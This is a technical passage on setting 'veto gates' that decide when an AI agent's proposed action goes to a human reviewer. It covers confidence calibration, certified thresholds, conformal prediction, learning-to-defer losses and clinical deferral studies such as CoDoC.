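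| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scores without stated costs are more a baseline than a failure, because those models weren't given the cost ratio. The last row is more worrying, because even with the accuracy and costs in the prompt and room to reason, Qwen3.5-9B got one decision in five wrong and GPT-5-mini got one in eight.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju nearly eliminated the errors by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers. Each answer copies the accuracy from the signal, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result exceeds 1. For example, an accuracy of 70% and a ratio of 4 give 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, so the model escalates. The fine-tuned model scored between 98% and 100% on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

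Without the signal, its score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually at 75–85%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because an invented accuracy of 80% leads to the right decision in most cases. At a ratio of 50 the model should escalate unless accuracy is above 98%, and at a ratio of 2 it should act whenever accuracy is above 50%. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends on the true figure, the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

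Training had therefore taught the model to apply a cost rule to an accuracy figure in the prompt, but not to estimate how likely its own prediction was to be right. A gate gains little from this, because one line of code can do the same multiplication without errors. The difficult part is producing the accuracy figure, which in the experiment came from a statistical rule fitted to thousands of past decisions.

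An agent trained on real outcomes comes closer to knowing its own chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state, at every step of a task, its chance of eventually succeeding. Each step earned a reward of 1 − (*p* − *Y*)², where *p* is the stated chance and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is highest on average when *p* equals the true probability. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between the stated chance and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

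The agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. It was much less able to tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. In two of the three environments with recorded attempts, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the agent's trained confidence did. This kind of estimate could help a team decide which tasks to supervise, but a veto gate has to identify the bad action within a task.

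### Newer models

The eight models in the escalation experiments are now old. Tests of newer models mostly measure stated confidence, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated at spotting AI-generated faces. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it answered questions from supplied evidence with about 98% reported confidence and was right about 82% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues gave the Ultra version 100 open geometry conjectures. It estimated an average 62% chance of resolving each one and resolved about 10%.

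Some models are underconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), where models had to name the author of a text, Claude Fable 5.2 reported 17.5% confidence on average and was right 27% of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 43% and was right 5% of the time. A gate that applied the same correction for overconfidence to every model would improve DeepSeek's estimates and make Claude's worse.

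Overconfidence may be becoming less of a problem. In the portrait study, most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but the leading July models were not. However, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol was still 16 points overconfident when it judged whether texts contained made-up claims.

Some evidence, however, suggests that larger models estimate their chances of success better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started. Qwen3.5-9B, which was also tested in the escalation experiments, was overconfident by 38–41 points, and the much larger GLM-5.2 by 13–15 points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports better scores for the larger model in every family it compares, though not always for the newer one. Its measure, the Brier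 score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result. A model can also improve this score simply by being right more often, which may explain part of the larger models' advantage.

Agents are also weak at judging when to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents solved 75–89% of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when some of it was missing and they had to decide when to ask a person for it.

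### Correcting a biased estimate

Suppose asking for review costs $2 and a mistake costs $20, so the gate should let an action run only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. The model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 actions, but only 85% of them are right. Since 95% is above the cut-off, all 1,000 run. If the model's confidence were accurate, there would be 50 mistakes, costing $1,000. Instead there are 150, costing $3,000. Asking a perfect reviewer about every action would have cost $2,000. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) likewise contains a proposition in which the gains from escalation depend on calibration.

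The standard remedy is recalibration. The builder collects held-out cases, which played no part in training the estimate, and checks which were right. If the model reported about 95% on 200 of them and 170 were right, the gate should convert a reported 95% to 85% and ask. With 200 cases, the true figure probably lies between 79% and 89%, just below the cut-off. With 40 cases and the same success rate, the range would be 71% to 93%, and the builder couldn't tell whether the gate should ask.

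Platt scaling needs fewer cases because it fits one smooth curve to all confidence levels instead of correcting each separately. It converts a score *x* into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*)), and the builder chooses *a* and *b* to match the observed results. The curve can lower every estimate or pull extreme ones toward the middle, but as long as *a* is positive, it keeps them in the same order.

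Recalibration therefore removes bias without adding information. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but couldn't change its AUROC of 0.58. When scores separate good patches from bad ones this weakly, accurate recalibration moves nearly all of them close to the average success rate of 35%. The gate then refers nearly every patch to a human or nearly none, depending on how the harm of a bad patch compares with the burden of asking. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose stated confidence is too high but ranks cases well enough to be worth recalibrating.

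The held-out cases should come from the actions the gate reviews. In the study of hallucination judges, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the specialized decision models, while the choice of model explained only 15%, so a correction fitted to public test questions may be very inaccurate for database changes. A team also needs to refit the correction whenever it switches models, and possibly for each type of action. A single curve fitted to a mixture of file edits and database conversions can be right on average but overstate the risk of the edits and understate the risk of the conversions.

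## Setting the threshold from reviewed cases

Recalibration corrects the probabilities, but the threshold still comes from the cost formula. A builder can instead set the threshold directly by trying different values on past actions that people have checked. The scores then don't need to be accurate probabilities, as long as they rank risky actions above safe ones. If every score is twice as high as it should be, the best threshold will also be twice as high.

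### From reviewed cases to a curve

The builder starts with a sample of the agent's proposed actions and determines whether each was right or wrong. The sample has to include actions that the gate would let run, because those actions cause the missed harm. Logs of past asks contain none of them, so someone has to review a random sample of actions that nobody was asked about.

The labels also have to be more reliable than a quick approval. If the people who check the sample notice only 80% of wrong actions, a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the true rate would be more than 7%. Errors in automatic labels also distort the measured rate. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a simulator's result guarantees nothing until its errors have been measured against real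 outcomes. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), a model judged whether agents had picked the right tool, and it agreed with humans on 93% of 200 audited outcomes. Correcting for the audit moved the estimated limits on two kinds of failure by up to five percentage points, which would make a 1% cap meaningless.

Next, the builder scores every case, tries a range of thresholds, and counts how many actions would run at each one and how many of those were wrong. The table shows these counts for 1,000 invented actions, 40 of them wrong.

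| Threshold | Asks | Coverage | Wrong actions that run | Share of unasked actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 60% | 1 | 0.17% |
| 0.05 | 150 | 85% | 7 | 0.82% |
| 0.10 | 80 | 92% | 13 | 1.41% |
| 0.30 | 20 | 98% | 28 | 2.86% |
| Never ask | 0 | 100% | 40 | 4.00% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. The term comes from selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, but only a better risk estimate can lower the curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two confidence scores for the same image classifier. One was the network's highest output, and the other was how much its output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. When the classifier answered for 60% of a large set of photographs,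 its error rate was 10% with the first score and over 20% with the second.

A curve for a veto gate should also reflect how bad each mistake is. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a gate for agents' tool calls. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible harm, the harm per call made without asking, averaged over coverage levels, was 0.0105 when they ranked calls by the estimated chance of failure, 0.0059 by the estimated consequence, and 0.0053 by the product of the two. Consequence alone did almost as well as the product, probably because the simulator gave irreversible actions much larger consequences than read-only ones.

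### Choosing a point on the curve

If the team knows its costs, it can choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. Suppose an ask costs $2, a mistake costs $50 and the reviewer is perfect. The total costs for the rows of the table are then $850, $650, $810, $1,440 and $2,000, so the best threshold is 0.05. The cost formula gives 0.04, but it assumes calibrated scores.

A team can instead cap missed harm and take the highest coverage that stays under the cap. If at most 1% of the actions taken without asking may be wrong, the best threshold in the table is again 0.05. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a cap for cases such as a car's autopilot, where it is hard to say how bad disengaging would be. A cap suits a team that must make a promise to a customer or an auditor, but it can be misleading when mistakes are already rare. If only 0.5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, a gate that never asks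 meets a 1% cap.

If the number of asks is fixed, the team doesn't need labels to set the threshold. If reviewers can answer 80 questions per 1,000 actions, the threshold is 0.10, because 80 actions score above it. The team can then use the labels to count the wrong actions that go to a reviewer (27 here) and those that run (13).

The threshold will usually perform better on the sample than on new cases, because the builder chose it for its results on the sample. The builder should therefore test it again on fresh labeled cases. If poor results lead the builder to pick another threshold, those cases have influenced the selection too, and the next test needs new ones.

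### How many cases a guarantee takes

At a threshold of 0.05, seven of the 850 unasked actions were wrong, but another sample of 850 might contain twelve. A statistical guarantee accounts for this variation by stating, for example, with 95% confidence that at most 1% of unasked actions are wrong. The 95% confidence means that if many teams followed the procedure, each with its own sample, no more than one in twenty would certify a threshold at which more than 1% of unasked actions are wrong.

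The arithmetic is simplest when the sample contains no harm. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability that *n* independent actions all turn out right would be 0.99^*n*. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 harmless unasked actions give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For a cap α and a permitted chance of error δ, the number is

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

A cap of 1% needs 299 cases, and a cap of 0.1% needs 2,995. These counts include only cases where the system did not ask, so at 85% coverage the team has to review about 352 actions to get 299 such cases. If one action in the sample is wrong, the 1% cap needs 473 cases instead of 299.

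The same binomial calculation gives an upper limit for any other count. At a threshold of 0.01, one wrong action in 600 gives a limit of about 0.8%, which is under the 1% cap. At 0.05, seven wrong actions in 850 give a limit of about 1.5%, so there isn't enough evidence that this threshold meets the cap, although its observed error rate is below 1%. Moving from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of asks from 150 to 400 per thousand actions. To show that 0.05 meets the cap at the same observed error rate, the team would need roughly 9,000 unasked cases.

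### Testing several thresholds

The more thresholds the builder tries, the more likely it is that a lucky sample will make a bad one look safe. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the permitted chance of error for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, which raises the number of harmless cases needed from 299 to 597.

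The correction can rule out a threshold that would pass on its own. If the true error rate at the 0.01 threshold were 1%, a sample of 600 actions would contain at most one wrong action 1.7% of the time. That is low enough to pass a test at the 5% level, but the table has five rows, so after the correction each row has to pass at 1%, and the builder can't certify any of them.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid the penalty. For each threshold, the builder tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the cap, and certifies the threshold if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under that hypothesis. The builder fixes the order of the tests in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest. Each test uses the full 5%, and testing stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.01 passes because a true error rate of 1% would produce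 a result at least this good only 1.7% of the time. At 0.05 that figure is nearly 40%, so the test fails and the builder uses 0.01.

This works because the builder can't certify any threshold whose true error rate exceeds the cap without also certifying the first such threshold in the order. Testing that threshold at the 5% level limits the chance of a false certificate to 5%, however many thresholds come later.

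The builder has to choose the order in which to test the thresholds without looking at the calibration cases, the labeled cases used for the tests. If only 100 calibration cases fall below the first threshold, that threshold can't pass at a 1% cap even if all 100 were harmless, and testing stops. The builder should therefore use separate data to find a starting threshold that lets enough actions run.

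Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the penalty in another way. They sort the cases by confidence and repeatedly halve the range that could contain the best threshold, so 5,000 cases require only 13 tests. They tried this on a network that misclassified about 6.5% of a set of small photographs in ten categories. With an error cap of 1% and 99.9% confidence, the network answered 79% of about 5,000 fresh photographs and got 0.92% of its answers wrong. On a harder set with 100 categories, coverage fell to 21% even with a looser cap of 2%.

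### What happens without the tests

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-order testing to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on 500 human-labeled comparisons, allowing a 10% chance that agreement with humans would fall below the target, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. These are the results for judging summaries, where the target was 90% agreement with the human majority.

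| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model's stated confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Pick the best threshold on the 500 cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Fixed-order testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last row uses three models and the other two use GPT-4 alone, so the coverage figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the tests nearly doubled the success rate at about the same coverage. Picking the best threshold on the sample fails about half the time because the chosen threshold's measured error is just under the cap, so its true error is about as likely to be above the cap as below it.

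Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, found much the same with newer models that return a decision score instead of text. They tested 47 combinations of model and dataset at six error caps, from 5% to 50%. Among the thresholds they could evaluate, the error on fresh cases exceeded the cap for 42.0% of those based on the raw score, 51.7% of those that did best on the calibration cases, and 7.8% of those that had passed fixed-order tests. The overshoot averaged 7.1 percentage points for the raw-score thresholds, with a worst case of 73, and 1.2 points for the best-on-calibration thresholds. A team that could accept 16% error instead of 15% might reasonably skip the tests, but it shouldn't rely on the raw score.

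The tests often fail to certify any threshold, especially under strict caps. At a cap of 5%, Messoudi and Mansar could certify one in only 10 of the 47 combinations. One of their datasets consists of recorded agent runs labeled safe or unsafe. With 250 calibration cases and a cap of 15%, only three of seven models had a threshold that passed, and two of those three had been trained on examples from the same dataset. Nearly half of these runs were unsafe, whereas most of a working agent's actions are fine. A 15% cap would therefore be much easier to meet in practice, but it would be far too loose for a team protecting customer records.

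### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use a different method to calibrate when a robot asks for help. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to list the robot's possible next steps and score each one. For example, if someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the options might include using the plastic bowl or the metal one. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

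The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a method for building sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. People labeled the right option in a calibration set of 400 example scenarios, which took 1.5 to 4 hours. For a success target of 85%, the basic method sorts the 400 scores the model gave to the right options and sets the cut-off so that 341 of them reach it. The right option in a new scenario of the same kind then has at least an 85% chance of reaching the cut-off. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues adjust the cut-off to make the guarantee hold with 99% confidence for the one set they have.

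In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options until their scores sum to a target, needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. Without any help the robot chose correctly 62% of the time. In a test without the physical robot, Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased toward certain answer letters. The success rate stayed at 87%, but the system asked in 86% of cases. A poor model therefore cost the user more questions while the success rate held up. (The guarantee covers the plan only, and the robot completed just 76% of the kitchen tasks because it sometimes fumbled the execution.)

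KnowNo's guarantee is weaker for a veto gate than it appears, because it covers all tasks together, including those where a person chose the step. In the kitchen trials, 13% of plans were wrong and 33% of trials ran without help. If all the wrong plans were in trials without help, about 40% of those trials went wrong, even though the system met its target. To limit harm from actions taken without asking, a builder has to apply the cap to those actions alone. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation.

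### Guarantees for agents' actions

Applications to software agents are recent and mostly untested in real use. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model that sorts a computer-using agent's actions into execute, ask and refuse. An operator sets its threshold by hand, and according to the paper, finding a good value for a new setting may take trial and tuning. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead calibrates its threshold on completed agent runs. Its procedure finds the thresholds that keep risk under a cap, then picks one by weighing the remaining risk against the number of human reviews and repeated searches. The procedure relies on conformal risk control. Zhang and colleagues note that this method limits average risk, which is a weaker assurance than a limit that holds with high confidence.

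Zhang and colleagues certified thresholds for their own simulated gate. They took one action from each of 40,000 runs, because the calculation assumes independent cases and actions within a run depend on each other. A team that reviews 299 actions from three long sessions therefore has much less evidence than 299 independent actions would provide. The gate met a cap of 0.014 on average harm with 62% coverage, and its true average harm was 0.0035, a quarter of the cap. No threshold passed at stricter caps, but with 160,000 runs the gate could meet a cap of 0.009.

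These samples are so large partly because Zhang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any harm score between 0 and 1 but is very loose when harm is rare. Even if a sample contained no harm, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 cases to certify a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The inequality that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend also works for graded harm scores, and it would require only 299 cases in the same situation. A builder should therefore check which inequality a tool uses before deciding that calibration requires too many cases.

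### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees are averages over cases like those in the calibration set. A sample of 299 harmless actions may include only three database conversions, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% for conversions. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% for each of ten types of action, the team needs at least 299 cases of each type.

The guarantees also stop applying under drift. A new agent model can cause drift, as can an attacker who writes instructions into a web page. Punzi and colleagues also note seasonal changes and biased sampling. Small changes may do little damage. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But both groups answered the same kinds of question, so the result is little evidence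 about what happens when a team moves a gate from code edits to payments. After a change like that, the team needs fresh labels or a method for updating the threshold during use.

The most serious gap is that the sample can miss rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 destroys a database, a sample of 2,995 actions has a 74% chance of containing none that do. The certificate would be valid, because the error rate is below 0.1%, but a destroyed database would count the same as a misspelled comment. Weighting each error by its harm fixes this but requires a larger sample. If the largest possible loss is $50,000, a 1% cap on the weighted loss allows an average loss of $500 per action. To certify an average below $5, the team would need about 30,000 cases with no harm in any of them. This is another reason to keep the written rules for severe, irreversible actions.

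### What to compare a gate with

A certificate shows that a gate keeps missed harm under a cap, but a much simpler policy might do so too. A test should therefore compare the gate with simpler policies on the same fresh cases. Always asking shows the most harm the reviewer can prevent and how much reviewer time that takes. A hand-written rule shows how well the team could do without collecting any data. Asking at random, as often as the learned gate does, shows whether the risk estimate picks cases better than chance. In the invented table, the threshold of 0.05 sends 150 actions to the reviewer, including 33 of the 40 wrong ones, while 150 random asks would find about six.

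The simulation by Zhang and colleagues allows most of these comparisons. The table below covers policies that use one kind of automated check, which removes 58% of errors and stands in for a reviewer with that catch rate who never makes a false veto. The random row is calculated from their figures because they didn't test that policy.

| Actions that get a check | Share checked | Average harm per task |
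|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.428 |
| Random | 49% | 0.307 |
| Highest estimated chance of failure | 49% | 0.233 |
| Highest estimated consequence | 49% | 0.195 |
| Every action that changes something | 42% | 0.196 |
| All | 100% | 0.180 |

Ranking by the probability of failure was clearly better than chance, but it did worse than a one-line rule that used fewer checks. It left more tasks free of any error (48% against 44%) because it also caught mistakes in harmless actions. Ranking by consequence only matched the rule. The learned gates did better than the rule when they could also try reversible actions in a sandbox and send irreversible ones to a human. With these options, ranking by the product of risk and consequence cut the harm to about 0.12. That result assumes that human approval removes 96% of errors, which few real reviewers would achieve.

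## Taking account of where the reviewer is better

People are better at some kinds of case than at others, which a single catch rate, such as the 96% in that simulation, doesn't show. A gate that chooses cases only by the system's uncertainty doesn't account for this difference and can make results worse. Suppose a system and a human face three equally common types of case.

| Case type | System is right | Human is right |
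|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 85% | 99% |

If the system answers everything, it is right 81.7% of the time. If the human has time for only one type, a threshold on the system's doubt sends them type B, where they do even worse than the system, and accuracy falls to 78.3%. Sending them type C instead gives 86.3%. No threshold on doubt can send C without B, and sending both gives 83.0% and doubles the human's work.

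A human can do much better than the system even when the system is fairly confident, because the human may know something the system doesn't. A radiologist may have read the patient's history, and a developer may know that a customer is in the middle of a migration.

### When to hand over a case

Learning to defer deals with this by counting every mistake, whoever makes it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers cases, together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the human answers. Their joint loss is

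P(the classifier answers and is wrong) + P(the human answers and is wrong)

They prove that the best rejector compares two probabilities for each case *x*. It hands the case over when

P(human is right | *x*) ≥ P(the most likely answer is right | *x*)

Under this rule, the system in the example hands type C to the human and decides types A and B itself. The rule can also account for the human's time by adding a penalty for each question. If asking a question counts as one twentieth as bad as a mistake, the human must be at least five percentage points more likely than the system to be right, which is still true for type C.

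If the reviewer were right 80% of the time on every type, the rule would become "hand over when the system is less than 80% sure", which is a fixed threshold on doubt. So when the reviewer's accuracy is the same on every type, a gate needs only the system's own doubt. The more that accuracy varies, the more a gate can gain by modeling it.

### Deferral as one more class

A neural network can't learn by minimizing the joint loss directly. Training makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But the joint loss counts mistakes, so it stays flat under most small changes and jumps only when a decision changes. Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions as the minimum of the joint loss.

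Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes gets an eleventh output for "defer", and the eleven outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. The loss on each training case is

−log *p*(correct answer) − [human was right] × log *p*(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. When the human was wrong, the loss rewards only the correct answer. When the human was right, it rewards both the correct answer and deferral.

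Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each output is proportional to the chance that choosing it would be right. Suppose each case has two possible answers. For type C, the answers have chances of 0.85 and 0.15 of being right, and the human has a chance of 0.99. Dividing each chance by their sum, 1.99, gives outputs of about 0.43, 0.08 and 0.50. The output for deferral is the largest, so the system hands the case to the human. For type B, the outputs are about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the system answers.

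The surrogate depends only on whether the human was right, so the builder doesn't have to model which wrong answer the human would give. That makes it easier to adapt to vetoes, where the reviewer's verdict on a proposal is either right or wrong.

### What the theorems guarantee

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimizing it would produce the best possible policy if the network could represent any rule and had unlimited data. Real models can represent only some rules, so a builder may also want realizable consistency. A surrogate has this property if minimizing it finds a classifier and rejector that make no mistakes together with the human, whenever the builder's class of models contains such a pair.

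A surrogate can have one of the two properties without the other. For example, a classifier might only be able to draw a straight line between two classes. Suppose the human is perfect on one large group of cases, which no line can separate, while a line easily separates the rest. The classifier should ignore the human's group and fit the rest. But the 2020 surrogate penalizes it for failing to fit cases that the human will answer anyway, so it learns a line that compromises between the two groups.

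Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that the 2020 surrogate lacks realizable consistency and proposed one that has it:

−2 log( *p*(correct answer) + [human was right] × *p*(defer) )

When the human is right, the classifier can minimize this loss equally well by answering correctly or by deferring, so it is free to specialize. On synthetic data where a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors, training with this loss gave 97.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the old surrogate loss.

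They also proved that, even when a perfect pair of linear rules exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Without deferral, a perfect linear classifier is easy to find when one exists. Deferral makes the problem hard because the algorithm must simultaneously choose which cases to answer and how to answer them.

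An exact method can still work for moderate amounts of data. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave it to a commercial solver. In a synthetic test with 1,000 cases, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The exact method had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new surrogate and 21.4% for the best older method. A builder with a few thousand reviewed actions and a simple linear gate could reasonably try the exact method, though it can overfit.

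They couldn't determine whether their surrogate was also consistent in the original sense. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is, and described a family of losses with both properties. Some of these work for any cost of deferral, including the kind a gate needs, which combines the human's mistakes with a penalty for asking.

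Mao and colleagues studied deferral to one human, but they cite several studies of deferral to more than one. In that setting, the best policy gives each case to whichever person or system has the lowest expected cost on it. A team with a database specialist and a security engineer therefore needs a separate estimate of each one's skill. (Sharing out cases when both are busy is a further problem.)

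### Gains with simulated and real humans

Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated humans with very uneven skills. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on sorting small photographs into ten classes, with a simulated expert that was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their method was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a simpler method that trains the classifier and a model of the human separately and then compares their confidence.

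The gains were smaller when the human answers came from real crowdworkers' labels for the same kind of photograph. The average worker was right 95.2% of the time (91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses). Mozannar and Sontag's method was 96.3% accurate and the comparison method 95.1%. But their method sent 48% of the images to the human, compared with 21% for the other, or about 23 extra questions for each mistake avoided. That may be worthwhile for X-rays, but few developers would accept it for routine file edits.

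Mozannar and colleagues later compared seven methods on a wider set of data. The table gives the accuracy of four of them on some of the tests.

| Test | Human answers | Own doubt | Comparison | 2020 surrogate | 2023 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, expert perfect on half the classes | Simulated | 74.7% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Photographs, crowdworkers | Real | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
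| Very noisy photographs | Real | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Hate speech | Real | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Reoffending | Real | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Cloudy areas in chest X-rays | Real | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

In the nine tests with real human answers, the system's own uncertainty scored best four times and the 2023 surrogate three times, and their scores were never more than 1.4 points apart. Some tests used only about 240 images per trial, so a one-point gap in those tests is two or three images. In the hate speech and X-ray tests, the "human" was one of the annotators whose consensus defined the correct answer, which probably makes the human look more accurate than an outsider would be.

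These results are a good reason to start with the comparison method, as Mozannar and colleagues themselves recommend. A builder should move to joint training only if the records show that reviewers are much better on some kinds of case than on others and the comparison method fails to use that difference.

Handing cases over can also distribute mistakes unfairly, even when the human treats everyone alike. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive more often when the tweets were in African-American English, with a gap of 0.226 in false-positive rates. When the researchers added a simulated human who was equally accurate on all tweets and used the comparison method to divide the work, the gap grew to 0.449. Their own method didn't do significantly better. A team therefore has to check the combined system for fairness, because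 checking the gate and the reviewer separately can miss the problem.

### CoDoC: a test on clinical records

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested deferral on records from breast cancer and tuberculosis screening. Their system, CoDoC, works with a diagnostic AI that the hospital can't retrain. CoDoC's only input is the confidence score the AI gives each scan.

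To set up CoDoC, a hospital collects past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. CoDoC estimates how often each combination of decision and diagnosis occurs at each score. Few patients in a screening program are ill, so it smooths these estimates to prevent a handful of cases from determining the result. It then finds the ranges of scores where clinicians do better than the AI and hands over scans in those ranges. In the three-type example, this method could learn to hand over cases with a score of 85% and keep those with a score of 70%, which a single threshold can't do.

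The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Two clinicians normally read each scan, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC sent uncertain scans through this process and decided the others itself. At one setting, it found 68.3% of cancers, against 67.6% for the clinicians. It also correctly cleared 96.9% of healthy women, against 96.1%, which meant about 200 fewer false alarms. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

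At another setting CoDoC found 71.0% of cancers but correctly cleared only 95.1% of healthy women, which means about 14 more cancers found and about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as a gain in detection with no meaningful loss elsewhere, because their test tolerated a drop of up to five points. Whether it is an improvement depends on the relative harm of a missed cancer and a needless recall, which the builder of a veto gate must also judge when setting *L* and *B*.

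Deferral doesn't always help. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial AI systems, but it didn't improve on the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases and use up to ten separate score ranges. It still barely improved on those two systems, so no rule that looked only at their scores could have done much better.

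A score can fail in this way when it lumps different kinds of case together. Suppose two equally common kinds both score 85%, and the human is right on 99% of the first and 71% of the second. The human's average is also 85%, so handing over all cases with that score gains nothing, although handing over only the first kind would gain a lot. A veto gate should therefore use the type of action as well as the risk estimate.

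Dvijotham and colleagues obtained these clinical results by combining recorded readings afterwards to simulate the new workflow. They say prospective studies, which would run the system on new patients, are still needed to confirm the benefit. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for grading liver scarring, with a similar division of skill. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, and combining them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74–92%.

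### The cost of learning a reviewer's skill

Learning to defer needs cases with both the correct answer and the human's own answer, which makes the data expensive. Predicting some of the human answers can reduce how many must be collected. In the crowdworker experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used human answers for only 5,000 images. They trained a model on these to predict where the human would be wrong, then used its predictions for the other 50,000.

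Training the classifier and rejector separately also saves labels, because the classifier can learn from cases the human never saw. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves that the worst-case loss in accuracy from separate training shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the rejector. A flexible classifier can fit most cases, so it has less need to specialize. In the paper's experiments with a simulated human, separate training also did better than joint training when the human had labeled only a small share of the data. An agent built on a large language model is very flexible, so a team with few human answers should probably train only the gate.

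Charusaie and colleagues also propose choosing which cases to show the human. Their algorithm starts with many candidate models of where the human makes mistakes. It asks the human only about cases where the candidates disagree, discards those that predicted wrongly, and repeats. It then uses a surviving model to fill in the missing human answers and trains the classifier and rejector on the completed data.

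In theory, the algorithm needs far fewer human answers than choosing cases at random. The number needed for an error of ε grows roughly as log(1/ε) with the algorithm and as (1/ε²) log(1/ε) with random cases. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about twice as many answers with the algorithm and about 200 times as many with random cases. But the proof assumes that a perfect classifier and rejector exist and that one of the candidate models predicts the human's mistakes exactly. The last assumption fails if, for example, a developer misses a faulty command on Friday afternoon that they would have caught on Monday morning. Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simple synthetic data with a simulated human.

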